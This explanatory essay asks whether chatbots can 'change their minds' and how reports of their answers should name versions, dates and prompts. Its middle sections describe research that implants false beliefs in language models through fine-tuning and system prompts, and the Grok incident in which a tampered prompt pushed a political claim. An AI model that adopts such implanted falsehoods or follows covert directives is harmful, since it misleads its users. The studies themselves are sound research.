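Programs that use a model through an application programming interface (API) select it by name. The name of a dated snapshot, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024, refers to one version. An alias refers to whichever version the developer currently assigns to it, much as "the prime minister" refers to different people at different times. Visitors to a chatbot's website may see only a product name.

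DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the model behind one alias changed twice in five months. On 24 April 2026, "deepseek-v4-flash" referred to a preview version. On 31 July, the company gave the name to a version with the same architecture and size but new posttraining. On 10 September, it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests under the old name to V4.1 Flash, which belongs to a new family of models and can also process images. Someone who used the name in June, August and late September therefore got answers from three different models. One model can also have two names, as in December 2025, when "deepseek-chat" referred to V3.2 with its reasoning mode off and "deepseek-reasoner" referred to V3.2 with it on.

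An alias, like "the prime minister", can refer to different things at different times. "The prime minister opposed the tax in 2020 and supports it now" can be true even if a different person now holds the office, but "The prime minister has changed his mind about the tax" cannot. Similarly, it can be true that the chatbot used to answer "Mont Blanc" and now answers that it depends on the border, even though no model has changed its mind.

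### Committees whose members change

Committees seem to be a counterexample, because they can change their minds when none of their members do. Suppose a geographical society's committee stated in 1990 that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe. In 2026, with entirely new members, it states that the answer depends on whether the Caucasus is part of Europe. We can say that the committee changed its mind, because its rules provide for replacing members, its decisions stand until it overturns them, and the new members can read the minutes and explain why they disagree with the earlier decision. If a chatbot is like a committee, it could be one speaker whose members are its successive versions.

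The comparison with a committee works for some reports of what a product said, but not for reports that it changed its mind. The committee adopted its 1990 statement by an agreed procedure, so the statement stands until someone overturns it. Version 1 produced A for one user, and nobody adopted A as the product's view, so version 2 isn't committed to it. Version 2 also has no record of version 1's conversations unless they are in its training data or context.

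A chatbot's old and new versions can also be in use at the same time under one name, unlike a committee's old and new memberships. DeepSeek's update of 31 July changed only the API and left the models in its app and on its website as they were. The next day, two people who reported what "DeepSeek" said could have been quoting different versions.

A company could make the comparison closer by publishing a policy on a question, with its reasons, and training each new version to follow it. If the company then revised the policy, we could say that it had changed its mind, but this would not show that any version had changed its mind.

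### Could training give a model a reason?

If the company trains version 2 from scratch, the two versions have no weights in common. They may agree on many things, but only because they learned from the same material. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights, so there is a better case that one subject persists, as a person does while she learns. DeepSeek's July update is harder to classify, because repeating the posttraining could mean adjusting the preview version or going back to the model as it was before posttraining. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news report in a deeplearning.ai newsletter, lists the differences between the new and old fine-tuning as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a changed answer reflects new evidence, a new reward or a side effect.

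Even fine-tuning that presents a model with evidence may not give it a reason to change its beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false claims, including that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the claim in a system prompt and making small direct edits to the weights.

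They tested whether the result behaved like a belief in three ways:

- To see whether it generalised, they gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- To see whether it resisted challenge, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
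- To see whether it resembled other beliefs internally, they used truth probes trained on general knowledge.

Fine-tuning on documents did well on all three tests, except for claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. When challenged on more plausible claims, the fine-tuned models usually maintained them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed. Prompting produced answers that generalised, but the models abandoned them when challenged.

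The researchers then used a stricter internal test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for any single direction in the model's activity that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, including truths implanted in the same way. They found one that separated most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, since the invented documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

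Llama 3.3 therefore meets two of the conditions for a change of mind about cakes fairly well. Its weights are a continuation of the old ones, and it had a stable earlier answer. The third condition is more doubtful. When the researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, it made little difference to how well the model adopted them. Stating the claims clearly and consistently mattered more. A person who revises a belief for good reasons should care who makes the claim. People also come to believe things through repetition, but then we tend to say that advertising or propaganda changed their minds. Similarly, "Fine-tuning changed what the model believes about cakes" is a better report than "The model changed its mind about cakes", if we attribute beliefs to it at all.

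### Changing only the system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. In a reply to a question about a baseball player's salary, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned arguments for it. The replies stopped within hours. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

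In the weak sense of "said", Grok said that the claim is highly debated. The episode is poor evidence that Grok believed this, because the instruction explains why it raised the subject. The prompt also explains why the replies stopped, so Grok did not change its mind then. xAI disowned the replies, so they were not its assertions, even if it was responsible for them. Whoever changed the prompt caused Grok to raise the subject, but without the wording of the instruction, we can't tell how much of each reply came from that person. It would therefore be rash to report the replies as that person's statements.

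News reports of the incident confused these subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) correctly attributes the explanation to xAI in its headline, but to Grok in its first sentence. SpaceDaily reported that Grok began deleting its replies, while Platformer wrote that "someone" had deleted them. When a user asked about the deletions, Grok answered that the reason was unclear and that X's moderation policies probably played a part. This reads like a guess, which suggests that Grok had not deleted the replies itself.

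A prompt can also bring out material that the model already learned in training. In July 2025 xAI removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and that such models first learn from unfiltered online data (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Attributing the words to the person who wrote the directive would be even less accurate here.

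In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model's answers went along with a false fact, they almost always named the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger also used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. By contrast, the prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' study mostly passed the standard truth probes. The two results don't directly conflict, because the studies used different models, prompts and measures.

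Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of facts, each time with the relevant fact in the prompt. Afterwards they put false facts in the prompt that the model had never seen in training. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent, and the lens no longer showed signs of disbelief. These apparent beliefs were easier to dislodge by challenging the model than beliefs implanted one at a time. Still, editing one line of this model's prompt can apparently change what it believes without changing its weights. Whether a model treats a prompt as an instruction or as information depends partly on its earlier training.

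### How much do answers change between versions?

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The abstract reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. They found that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, and that the decline disappeared when they tried 500 composite numbers. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

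Their criticism also applies to reports of belief. A single habit of guessing changed between the two versions, and neither version necessarily had an opinion about any of the numbers. Yet someone who compared the versions' answers number by number would seem to find hundreds of changed opinions.

Studies of more recent models have found changes in both directions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for "negative flips", which are questions that an old version answers correctly and a new one gets wrong. The rate of negative flips is

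P(new version wrong | old version right).

In five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems from one programming test, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The old version's low confidence did not fully explain these changes. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey, one of the loudest animals on land. The researchers count Qwen3's answer as wrong, but the versions may have differed on whether "on Earth" includes the sea.

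Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three generations of each of four series of open models on tests of trustworthiness in *The Moving Target*. On average, scores changed between generations by much more than they would expect if nothing had changed. They complain that developers routinely carry an old score over to a new version in their documents. A reporter makes the same mistake if she uses a test of version 1 to support a claim about what "the chatbot" believes today.

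Political answers also change between versions, but not steadily in one direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how evenly models treat paired requests from opposing political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2. *POW* (2025) found that later models from most providers were more left-leaning and liberal than earlier ones. But Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu found a rightward shift across versions of ChatGPT, as reported in PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*. Both findings can be right, because the studies used different tests and models.

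Some apparent changes between versions are due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a "null test", which compares two sets of answers from the same version before comparing different versions. If version 1 names Mont Blanc 70 per cent of the time, the number of Mont Blanc answers in two sets of ten will differ by at least two in about 46 per cent of comparisons, and by at least four in about 8 per cent. So if version 1 names Mont Blanc seven times and version 2 names it five times, that difference is not enough to conclude that anything has changed.

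A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another team's August results from the same API. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. Differences between the two teams' methods could explain part of this, but GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, which makes that explanation less likely.

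### What a checkable report names

In its 2023 guidance on citing AI tools, the Modern Language Association asks writers to give the prompt, the tool and its version, the company and the date. This is enough for a single quotation, but a claim about how a model usually answers needs more detail, which good research papers include. For example, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, name the model, use the exact wording of published survey questions in each language, and state that they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.

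A report that others can check should therefore give:

- the version, by its dated snapshot if it has one, and whether the answer came from the API or an app
- the date, because an alias may since have moved
- the full prompt and its language, with any earlier messages and the system prompt if the reporter knows it
- the temperature and the reasoning setting
- the number of answers, and how they were divided.

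Reports of a model's behaviour need to include the reasoning setting, because fine-tuning can affect answers differently with reasoning on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and similar matters hardly changed until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. A report that fine-tuning had left the model's behaviour unchanged would have been true only with reasoning on.

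For A and F, a suitable report might be: "On 3 March, we asked version 1 for the highest mountain in Europe in ten new conversations in English with the default settings. It named Mont Blanc seven times and Elbrus three times. On 5 October, we asked version 2 the same question ten times, and each time it answered that it depends on whether the Caucasus counts as Europe." The reporter should also keep the transcripts, because developers can withdraw a version within months, and nobody outside the company can then ask it again unless the developer has published its weights.
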